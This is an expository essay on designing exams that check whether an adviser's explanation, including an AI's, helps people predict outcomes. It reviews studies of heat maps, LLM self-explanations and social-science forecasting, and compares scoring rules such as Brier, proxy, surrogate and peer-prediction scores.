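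An influential early experiment tested *heat maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and compared six ways of making these maps. Three times, participants studied five images with the model's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Only some participants also saw heat maps while studying. Nobody saw a heat map during the tests, because it might have given away the answer.

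The researchers measured the *utility* of each method by dividing people's accuracy after studying its heat maps by their accuracy after studying without them. A utility of 1 means the maps didn't help. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests for the most useful method in each task.

| What the model had to identify | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
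| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and the best heat maps helped people discover this. In the husky and fox tasks, the model misclassified half of the images shown, so people who named the animal they saw would have predicted the model's answers badly.

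Colin and colleagues then checked whether the heat maps that reflected the model most accurately were also the most useful. They measured accuracy by removing the pixels a map marked as important and seeing how far the model's score for its decision fell. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and in the husky and leaf tasks the least useful methods were among the most accurate. The researchers think heat maps failed with the foxes because they show which part of an image matters but not what about that part matters. For example, a map may highlight an ear without showing whether the ear's pointed shape or its size affected the decision.

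The methods in that experiment also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden the benefit of a correct explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoided this problem by simulating the AI, so the researchers knew the true reason for every decision. The 200 participants saw jagged curves. Each curve contained either a peak that put it in class A or a valley that put it in class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A highlighted region showed participants where to look, and it overlapped with the peak or valley that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

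| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would have given 50%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups may be due to chance, but accuracy was clearly lower in the other two. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

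Among people given fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others did little better than guessing. Nobody got more than 75% right with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct. A low average score alone therefore can't show whether an adviser's explanation was wrong or most people failed to understand it. If a few examinees do far better than luck would explain, the explanation probably contained something useful.

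People who predicted accurately could not always say what they had learnt. Of the 23 high scorers in the group with fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have recognised the pattern without being able to describe it. People's judgements of their own understanding were also unreliable. In the two groups with the least correct explanations, 40% and 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were about as accurate as guesses.

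### Predicting language models

Language models are harder to use as an answer key because the same prompt can produce different replies. A question such as "Will the model refuse this request?" should therefore name the exact model version and settings, or ask whether it will refuse in at least 50 of 100 runs. Long replies are also difficult because nobody can list every acceptable reply in advance. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) deals with this by checking whether a reply contains the individual pieces of information a person would expect.

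The answer key should also come from the model's actual behaviour. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked people to write instructions for a chatbot and predict its personality. It found that they misjudged 11 of 15 traits, such as empathy and flattery. But it took the correct answers from patterns of activity inside the model, not from its replies. If those patterns are an imperfect guide to behaviour, some people may have been right about how the chatbot would talk.

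*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared 28 volunteers' predictions of GPT-4's answers with its real answers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck. The second predictions may also have been better because people had already thought about the question once.

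Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Persuasive but irrelevant explanations sometimes did harm. One volunteer predicted what GPT-4 would say about police officers from a remark that other jobs were more dangerous than a mail carrier's. GPT-4 was already an old model when the study appeared, so current models may explain themselves better. But an examiner should not take an examinee's greater confidence as a sign that the explanation worked.

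People also bring expectations formed from dealing with other people. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) had people look at one answer and predict whether whoever gave it would get another question right. When they expected a correct answer, they were right more often about humans than about language models.

Sometimes, though, people can predict a complex model without any explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts in the order that one of 25 algorithms had ranked them. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would themselves. This held even for algorithms that used a language model. If any of these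 conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for an algorithm that only counted words.

An examinee may predict a model well by common sense alone, so a high score needs to be compared with the scores of people who never heard the adviser. Replacing those people with language models to save money is risky. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time.

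*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations usually changed language models' predictions of another model's decisions only slightly. The researchers suspect that the predicting models mainly solved the task themselves, although the results don't prove that they ignored the explanations. On several datasets they predicted over 70% of the decisions from only a task description and the names of the possible answers. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class 1", an explanation could score well just by revealing which name belonged to which label. They recommend testing an explanation that reveals only this alongside the real ones, and including many cases that the model gets wrong. Both precautions suit human exams too. In the cases the model gets wrong, an examinee who merely knows the right answers will predict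 badly.

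## Questions answered by experiments not yet reported

You can run a program and see within seconds what it does, but to learn whether cash grants help small businesses in Iraq, researchers have to hand out the money, wait, and question the owners. They do this for their own reasons, so an examiner can use the results without paying for the experiment.

Social scientists have collected many forecasts of research results, mainly to find out how surprising the results are. The forecasts also show how well people who know a field predict its next findings. Recognised experts often score no better than outsiders, which is a problem for exams graded by outcomes. Either the questions didn't require knowledge of the field, or the experts' knowledge didn't help them predict new results. An examiner needs to know which, because better questions would solve only the first problem.

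### How researchers collect and mark the forecasts

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a free website, launched in 2020, where researchers describe a study and ask people to predict its results. In one survey, people predicted how the price of a laptop repair would depend on what the customer told the shop.

The platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* recommends that a survey summarize the study, explain how the researchers will measure the outcome, and then ask the forecasting questions. The researchers choose at least one key question and agree to report its result when the study ends. They can collect forecasts before the experiment, partway through it, or after it ends but before anyone has looked at the results, because researchers who know the results may be tempted to ask only about the unusual ones.

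Katie Hoeberling, who helped to run the platform, explains that it records when each forecast arrived, which can prove that the forecast came before the results. It also records when the researchers first saw the forecasts, which can prove that the forecasts didn't influence how they ran the study. Forecasters can't see each other's answers before giving their own, a rule that an exam also needs to prevent copying. The platform's *FAQ* gives this independence as a reason for not running a prediction market.

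Most of these forecasts are numbers, such as the average effect of a treatment. Scoring them by squared error rewards honesty, as the Brier score does for probabilities, because examinees minimize their expected error by reporting the mean of what they believe. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) used this rule in *Predicting Experimental Results*, the study described below. They promised five randomly chosen participants $1,000 each, minus the participant's mean squared error divided by 200.

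The best number to report depends on the marking rule. The platform's leaderboard, *Top Forecasters* (2025), uses the plain distance between forecast and result, measured in standard deviations, so the best report is the median. In *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) offered some forecasters a fixed payment if their forecast fell within set bounds, so the best report is the middle of the most likely range. If an examinee thinks that a treatment has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of raising scores by 10 points, the best report is 4 under the squared error, but 0 under the plain distance or narrow bounds. The examiner therefore has to tell examinees which rule applies.

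### The first 100 projects

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. The projects had received 53,298 forecasts, on 1,482 key questions by Vivalt's (2025) count. Results were available for 66 projects, which had received about 34,000 of the forecasts according to the survey page *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025). More than a third of the forecasts therefore could not yet be graded. If researchers are slower to report disappointing results, the graded projects will make forecasters look less over-optimistic than they are.

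Even on the graded projects, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. But the average forecast was still informative, because treatments with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects.

Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field of the study didn't help. In the platform's standard survey, forecasters report only whether they have done research on the topic or in the setting, which is a crude measure of what they know. For example, someone who has published on cash transfers may know nothing about the towns where a new programme is running.

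People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt, who could follow individuals from one study to the next, attributes this to overconfident forecasters.

Forecasters who were accurate in one study also tended to be accurate in others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of superforecasters. A panel of motivated people who forecast regularly did better than other users, but repeat forecasters in general did not, so experience alone doesn't explain the panel's success.

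This stable skill complicates an exam on a particular subject, because a good score may come from a general skill, such as knowing that most treatments do less than people hope. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to improve forecasts by shrinking them and giving more weight to people with a good record. An examinee could shrink their forecasts without learning anything about the subject. Suppose someone expects two teaching programmes to raise test scores by 10 and 20 points, and the true effects are 4 and 8. Halving both forecasts reduces the errors from 6 and 12 points to 1 and 2.

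### Experts and outsiders on 15 treatments

DellaVigna and Pope tested more directly whether expertise helps, by giving experts and outsiders the same forecasting task. In their experiment, 9,861 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Every worker received $1, and each of 18 groups had a different incentive. Some earned a bonus for every 100 points, some earned money for charity, and some had to wait weeks for their bonus.

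The forecasters saw the average scores of three groups, one that earned no bonus, one that earned 1 cent per 100 points and one that earned 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the average scores of the other 15 groups. A research assistant monitored the data, and DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at those 15 results until the academic experts had submitted their forecasts.

The average forecast of the 208 experts was accurate, missing by 94 points on average, or 5% of a typical score, and had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and only 4% beat the group's average forecast. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts reduced the error to 114 points.

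None of the usual signs of expertise improved accuracy. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academic experts. Experts who had published on the topic of a treatment were no better at predicting its result, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5%. This surprised the experts, who had expected their most cited colleagues to be more accurate.

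Whether the experts outperformed outsiders depends on the measure of accuracy. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the experts, and the online workers did worst. But all three groups ranked the treatments about as well as the experts did. The rank correlation between a typical person's forecasts and the results was about 0.4 in every group. The correlation for the group's average forecast was 0.83 among the experts and 0.95 among the online workers.

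Both findings can be true because many outsiders guessed too low for every treatment. If three treatments lead to scores of 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100, someone who predicts 1,600, 1,700 and 1,800 is wrong by 300 points each time but has the order right. A quarter of the online workers predicted an overall average at least 200 points too low, but almost no experts did. The experts' extra knowledge was about how many points people score, not which incentives work best. An exam on an adviser's theory of motivation should therefore grade the predicted order of the effects separately from their predicted size.

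Performance on one question predicted accuracy better than credentials did. A non-expert who was 100 points more accurate on a simple bonus treatment was about 30 points more accurate on the others, while for experts the difference was only 9 points. Using measures like this, DellaVigna and Pope picked out the top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students, who beat the experts by 15% on treatments not used in the selection.

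### When "no effect" beats the experts

Simple rules, like outsiders, are a useful comparison. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with those of very simple rules. The table covers all of these studies except DellaVigna and Pope's.

| What the scientists predicted | Average prediction | Measured result |
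|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from 53 ways to encourage exercise | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase in the desired behaviour in trials by US "nudge units" | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Share of published psychology findings that a repeat study would confirm | 54% | 32% |

In the first three studies, always predicting no effect was much more accurate than the scientists' predictions. For gym visits, its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 6.02 for the scientists. On the psychology findings, the scientists had a Brier score of 0.31, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the economists predicted the results of the other treatments about as well as a straight line drawn between the three results everyone had seen.

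Experience may reduce the bias a little. In the nudge trials, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, about 1.4 points less than those who had run none, but the difference could be due to chance.

An exam about a treatment should use "no effect" as one of its baseline forecasts. If the best-taught examinees can't beat it, the exam hasn't shown that the lesson helped them predict. This baseline is weaker when examinees must predict which of several treatments will work best, because it doesn't rank them.

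*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reviews 104 papers that include forecasts of research results. It gives the example of an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many were returned, a result that economists predicted badly.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
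| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists expected money to make almost no difference, but people returned wallets with more money much more often. Shrinking the forecasts would not have corrected this error. Ranking the wallets by how often people return them would make a good exam question, because an examinee who had learnt why people return wallets could get it right where most economists would not.

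People can also be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced software developers expected early-2025 AI tools to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. An exam on this subject would have to use the measured times as its answer key, not the developers' impressions.

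Forecasters sometimes understand a treatment but misjudge the circumstances in which it is tested. David McKenzie and Edward Miguel, in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, describe a trial of three programmes to reduce irregular migration from the Gambia. The programmes had smaller effects than experts predicted. By the time they ran, a change of government, new European asylum laws and the pandemic had already reduced migration, leaving less to prevent, but local experts still thought migration was much higher than it was. An examiner can separate the two kinds of knowledge by telling examinees what happened in the untreated group and asking them to predict only the difference the treatment made.

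### Forecasts of social trends

Circumstances matter even more when nobody controls them. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams of scientists to forecast up to 12 measures of US society, such as life satisfaction, support for the two main parties and racial bias. Each team received 39 months of data and predicted the next 12 months, starting in May 2020.

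The scientists were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. They beat all three simple comparison methods on only one of the 12 measures. Those methods were the past average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts at the latest value and adds random changes. In a second round that November, 120 teams beat all three on five measures.

Knowledge of the subject helped here, unlike on the prediction platform. Teams were more accurate on a measure if a member had published research about it. But this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and an exam of ordinary length would be unlikely to detect such a small advantage. Experience of earlier forecasting tournaments explained about 1%. Confidence again did not predict accuracy.

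The advantage may come more from method than from theory. In the first round, scientists who used past data in their forecasts did better than the public, while those who relied only on theory or intuition did not. Simpler statistical models also did better than complex ones.

The scientists probably knew more than their low first-round scores suggest, because many of the measures changed unusually in the pandemic's first six months and the teams had received no data from that period. Later forecasts for the same months were more accurate once the teams had those data. The low scores may only mean that nobody could have foreseen those changes from the data available in May 2020, and they don't show that the scientists' theories were wrong.

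### Why experts may score like outsiders

When experts predict no better than outsiders, the comparison alone can't show whether the problem is with the questions or the experts. It helps to know how predictable the answers were. If both groups do well, the questions probably don't need specialist knowledge. If both do badly but some other method does well, the answers were predictable, but the experts' knowledge wasn't enough to predict them. If every method fails, the outcome may depend on chance or on facts nobody had.

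Ranking DellaVigna and Pope's treatments is the best example of a question that doesn't need specialist knowledge, since the online workers' average forecast got the order almost exactly right. Language models provide further evidence. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology reports that a version of the study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In that version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, including on studies still unpublished when its training data ended. Like people, it overestimated the size of the effects.

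In a separate experiment about emotions and gender, Woike found that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, and the pooled forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87, so the results were clearly predictable. An examinee could probably answer many such questions with a general sense of how people behave. This doesn't prove that specialist knowledge is useless, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of social science.

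Experts in AI research have failed to predict results that were predictable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers pairs of ideas, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better in tests. They recruited five experts for each of five topics, and 68% of the 25 had published on their topic. Across 45 pairs, the majority vote of the five experts on each topic was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

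The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, which is only seven more correct answers than the experts gave, and luck could account for much of the gap. But it was also right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which luck can't explain. Past results therefore contained useful patterns, and the experts seem to have missed some of them. For example, they often chose the idea with more complicated mathematics when it was the worse one.

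Before this training, the same model did no better than guessing, even with the older papers. So reading about a field may not be enough to predict its results without practice on many past outcomes. If people are similar, an examinee could understand an adviser's explanation and still forecast badly at first. Practice questions on finished experiments would reduce this problem, if the examinees haven't read the results.

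### Results that knowledge can reach

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers that appeared after March 2025. Other experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

The experts were right only about 20% of the time. Guessing would have produced some of those correct answers, because 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. But accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. At most about a fifth of their answers could have been to questions they rated most feasible, because a larger share would have raised their overall accuracy above 20%.

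Their knowledge did reach some new results, then, and they could tell which ones. A plain percentage of correct answers hides this ability, but probabilities reveal it. Suppose that an expert has an 80% chance of being right on a fifth of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, and states those probabilities. The average Brier score for predicting whether each answer is right is

0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.07.

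Someone who is right equally often, but can't tell the two kinds of question apart and says 20% every time, scores 0.16.

The language models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, were right on 14% to 26% of the questions. Their own ratings of feasibility were almost useless, but they did better on the questions the human experts had rated feasible. The experts' ratings therefore reflected something about the questions, not just what each expert knew.

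The study had no group of outsiders, so it can't show how much of the 80% came from specialist knowledge. Some of the feasible questions may have been easy for anyone with a science degree. Giving physicists the biology questions and biologists the physics questions would test this. If accuracy on the feasible questions fell sharply, those questions would be good tests of specialist knowledge.

An examiner should also check that an experiment would give the same answer if repeated. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* by having two AI models each carry out the same 66 ideas for improving machine-learning programs. The two results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation for 58 of the ideas, so most of the answers depended on the idea and not on which model carried it out. Some of the exceptions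 were vague ideas, such as adding more data without saying which, so the two models had in effect run different experiments.

In the main part of the study, five recent models predicted the results of 269 ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right about whether an idea would help or harm 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variation with the results. All five models predicted changes that were too small, whereas people forecasting social science results usually predict changes that are too large. An examinee who had learnt to shrink every forecast would therefore do worse here. The study had no human forecasters, so it shows that many of these results are predictable but not whether human experts could predict them.

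### Choosing experiments for an exam

For the asthma trial, the examiner could show the draft questions to lung specialists, doctors from other fields and people with no medical training, none of whom have heard the adviser's explanation. If all three groups do well on a question, the examiner can't use it to measure what the adviser taught. The examiner can't score the groups' answers until the trial's results are in, but can try similar questions on finished trials that the participants haven't read about.

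If only specialists do well on a question, it tests existing knowledge of the field and suits an adviser who is teaching beginners what specialists already know. A beginner who matches the specialists after the lesson has probably learnt something useful, especially if similar beginners who studied something else do not improve.

When an AI adviser knows more than any specialist, the most revealing questions may be those that specialists consider unpredictable. In *SciPredict*, the experts got about 5% of such questions right. If examinees taught by the AI got 40% right, they would have learnt something the experts didn't know, provided that nobody had leaked the results. Keeping only the questions that specialists considered predictable would remove this evidence. But if the examinees also got only 5% right, the examiner could not tell whether the lesson had failed or the results really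 were unpredictable. The exam therefore needs both kinds of question, with the specialists' ratings recorded before the results arrive.

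## Grading before the outcomes are known

A program can answer an exam question in seconds, but forecasts about the asthma trial can't be graded until its results appear. Forecasting closes on January 31, 2028, and the results may not appear until the end of December, a wait of up to eleven months.

### What the wait costs

Suppose a hospital has to decide in March 2028 which of its doctors understand the new drug well enough to prescribe it. It would have to decide without the grades. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the similar example of an intelligence agency that wants to hire good forecasters and can't wait for enough of their questions to resolve.

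Late grades are also poor feedback. An examinee who learns in December that her January forecast was badly wrong may not remember why she made it, and may have repeated the mistake many times since.

Some examinees will have left before the outcomes are known. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho paid people to forecast the same events in five rounds over eleven weeks. Only 222 of the 302 people in the first round took part in the last. Examinees who stay may change their minds. If an examinee believes in mechanism A in January but rejects it in June after talking to a specialist, a grade in December will describe a belief she no longer holds.

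### Results that exist but are sealed

An examiner can avoid the wait by asking about finished studies whose results nobody outside the research team has seen. Examinees still have to predict these results, just as they would future ones. After they submit their forecasts, the researchers reveal the results, and the examiner can use them to calculate real Brier scores the same day.

The results must stay secret, though, and researchers often present findings at conferences or circulate drafts before publication. An AI adviser might find a draft in its training data or through a web search, and include the answer in its explanation. The examiner should choose an adviser whose training ended before the study produced any results, and switch off its web access. Someone who has no contact with the examinees should keep the file.

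The researchers can prove that they didn't alter the file after seeing the forecasts by publishing a *hash* of it before the exam. A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from the file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash, so once the file is public, anyone can check it against the hash. The researchers should add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, because otherwise somebody could hash every plausible result and see which one matches.

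To reveal a leak, the examiner might ask a trap question, such as the last digit of the number of patients who completed the trial. Understanding asthma doesn't help predict that digit, so an examinee who gives 95% probability to the correct one has probably seen the results.

Grades can also reveal results. If an exam has only one question, an examinee who gave Yes a probability of 85% and receives a score of 0.02 can work out that the answer was Yes. When the results must remain secret until publication, the examiner should report only a pass or fail based on many questions.

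Studies that have stayed unpublished for years may mostly be ones that found no effect, so an exam on them would favour anyone who always predicts no effect. It is safer to agree with research teams in advance to use every study they finish in a set period, whatever it finds.

### Short-horizon questions as a sample

If no suitable study has finished, the examiner can ask about events that will happen soon and treat the examinee's predictions as a sample of what they could predict further ahead. For example, under mechanism A, signs of airway inflammation should decrease within two weeks of the first dose. A small laboratory study could check this in a month, whereas counting attacks takes a year.

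But that question tests only the first step of the explanation. The drug might reduce inflammation, as the adviser said, but prevent most attacks by relaxing the muscles. An examinee could then do well on the early question and badly on the later ones about attacks.

The evidence from general forecasting is also mixed. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, in which short-term and long-term performance correlated at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination (telling the two outcomes apart). At 0.44, experts who are one standard deviation better than average over short horizons will typically be less than half a standard deviation better over long ones.

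Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, offer a possible reason. They argue that forecasters need to know both the present state of the world and the causes that will change it, and that more and better information about both usually becomes available as an event approaches. They therefore treat errors made close to the resolution as worse signs than early ones, and propose a Brier score that gives them more weight. By the same reasoning, a bad score on short-horizon questions is a clear warning, but a good score is weak evidence that the examinee could predict events a year away, because shortly before an event the latest news may be all an examinee needs.

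Mixing short and long horizons doesn't help if the examiner publishes grades early. ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models with those of people, has this problem. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and those tend to have the shortest horizons.

### Proxy scores

An examiner can compute a proxy score as soon as the last forecast arrives, without knowing the outcome. The examiner first combines everyone's forecasts into one, usually by averaging them. If r is an examinee's forecast and c is the combined forecast, the examinee's mark is the squared distance between them, (r − c)², and lower is better.

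Witkowski and colleagues worked out when this gives the best expected mark to the best forecast. Let θ be the true probability of Yes, and let b be the group's bias, the average amount by which c is too high or too low. The expected mark is then

(r − θ − b)² + the variance of c.

The examinee's forecast doesn't affect the variance. If b is zero, the examinee closest to the true probability gets the best expected mark, as under the Brier score. The group can be wrong about individual questions as long as its errors average out. If b isn't zero, the best expected mark goes to whoever shares the group's bias.

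A plain average tends to be too cautious, because each person has only part of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each toss it once in private. Someone who sees heads should say that the next toss has a 68% chance of heads. If both saw heads, their average is 68%, but the two tosses together justify 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore moved the average, m, towards 0 or 1 with the formula

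c = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 70% into 84%.

They tested these scores on one year of data from the Good Judgment Project. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, and used the real outcomes of 30 of those questions to decide which member of each pair was better. They then checked how often scores on other questions gave the same result. Proxy scores did so slightly more often than real Brier scores with up to four questions, but less often with five or more.

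Proxy scores probably do well with few questions because luck affects them less. More questions average out the luck in real scores, but not the bias in the group's forecasts. The researchers estimated that with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time and real scores 82%.

Atanasov and Himmelstein split 515 forecasters' questions into halves. Proxy scores on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with real accuracy on the other, or 0.52 when the proxy scores used only first forecasts. The correlation for real scores was 0.74. Himmelstein and colleagues found that proxy scores were most useful for filtering out people who make large errors, and less useful for separating strong forecasters from each other.

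Examinees who know they will be marked by their distance from the group's average have a reason to guess that average instead of saying what they believe. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did not have this incentive, because the project ranked them by real outcomes.

### When the best-informed examinee disagrees with the group

Suppose ten people forecast the subgroup question in the asthma exam. Nine ignored the adviser and trust the specialists' mechanism B, so they say 20%. The tenth understood the adviser and says 85%. The group's average is 26.5%. Assume the adviser is right, so the true probability is 85%.

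| Examinee | Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 20% | 0.004 | 0.55 |
| The best-informed | 85% | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The proxy score ranks the best-informed examinee last by a wide margin. Moving the average towards 0 with the formula above makes this worse, because it lowers the combined forecast to 11.5% and raises that examinee's penalty to 0.54.

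This is a serious flaw when the adviser is an AI that knows more than the specialists, since it will sometimes teach things that most people don't believe. Testing only people who learnt from the adviser doesn't solve this because, as with WOMAC, a class that shares a mistake gives good marks to anyone who repeats it. A proxy score can be a reasonable provisional mark on subjects where the group is usually right, but it can't show that one person has learnt something the group doesn't know.

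### Correcting for a stand-in's mistakes

*Surrogate scoring* also replaces the missing outcome, but with a yes/no stand-in that has a known error rate. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) showed how to correct the score so that the stand-in's errors cancel on average.

Suppose a quick laboratory test predicts the answer to the subgroup question and is wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is true. The corrected score is

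(0.8 × Brier score if the test is right − 0.2 × Brier score if the test is wrong) / 0.6.

An examinee who said 85% gets −0.21 if the test result is Yes and 0.96 if it is No. If the true answer is Yes, the test result is Yes 80% of the time, so the examinee's average score is 0.02, the same score the real outcome would have given.

Individual scores can be negative, and they vary so much that an exam would need many more questions. A more basic difficulty is finding a stand-in with known error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report on a project that predicts whether published findings will hold up when repeated, calls this the remaining challenge.

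When no such test exists, Liu and Chen use other people's answers as the stand-in and estimate how often those answers are wrong from patterns across many questions. This method assumes that people's mistakes are independent given the true answer, which isn't the case in a class that has learnt the same false claim. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scores matched real scores slightly better than proxy scores did across 14 datasets, but a shared error from a single teacher is a harder test of the method.

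### Rewarding predictions of other people's answers

In *peer prediction*, an examinee's answer counts as a forecast of what another examinee will answer. Suppose the examiner knows that someone who privately thinks Yes should expect a randomly chosen peer to answer Yes with 80% probability, and someone who thinks No should expect this with 30% probability. The examiner then treats the answer "Yes" as an 80% forecast that the peer will answer Yes, and "No" as a 30% forecast, and computes the forecast's Brier score from the peer's actual answer.

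If everyone else is honest, an examinee who thinks the answer is Yes has an expected score of 0.16 for answering Yes and 0.41 for answering No. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

But if everyone says Yes to every question without thinking, each person scores 0.04, and anyone who switches to No gets a worse score, 0.49. This is also an equilibrium, and in this example it gives people better scores than honesty does. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one, but Witkowski and colleagues describe the evidence on whether this is a problem in practice as mixed. Under newer rules, honesty scores at least as well as any other equilibrium, but at least one other equilibrium scores equally well.

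The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks for two things: the examinee's own answer, and an estimate of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and separately rewards accurate estimates. The main part of the mark is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share).

Suppose 30 of 100 examinees say Yes to the subgroup question. They know their view is unusual and predict that 25% of examinees will say Yes, while the other 70 predict only 10%. The geometric averages of these predictions, which the rule uses, are 13% for Yes and 85% for No. Higher marks are better, and the mark is ln(0.30/0.13) = 0.82 for Yes and ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.20 for No. Unlike a proxy score, this rule can favour a well-informed minority.

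The argument for honesty is that people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Someone who finds mechanism A convincing has reason to believe that more people find it convincing than the rest of the group expects. The argument holds if the group is large, people start from the same assumptions, and the others answer honestly.

However, an answer can be surprisingly common without being true. If the adviser had taught 30 people a falsehood that the others had never heard of, it would earn the same 0.82. The mark shows that the 30 have had information the others lack, but an outcome is still needed to show whether that information was correct.

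### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) develop a simpler rule for questions that nobody can settle soon. They divide people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate, and score each person by the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median.

Each forecaster expects the other team to look for the truth, so the best way to match its forecast is to look for the truth too. Karger and colleagues illustrate the weakness in this reasoning with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. After serious work, each would say 500 million. A quick web search suggests 100 million, and the laziest answer is zero. If all three give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it, so it can be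 an equilibrium for everyone to give a lazy answer.

Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work and the others know that at least one person does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. This assumes that everyone who investigates carefully reaches the same answer.

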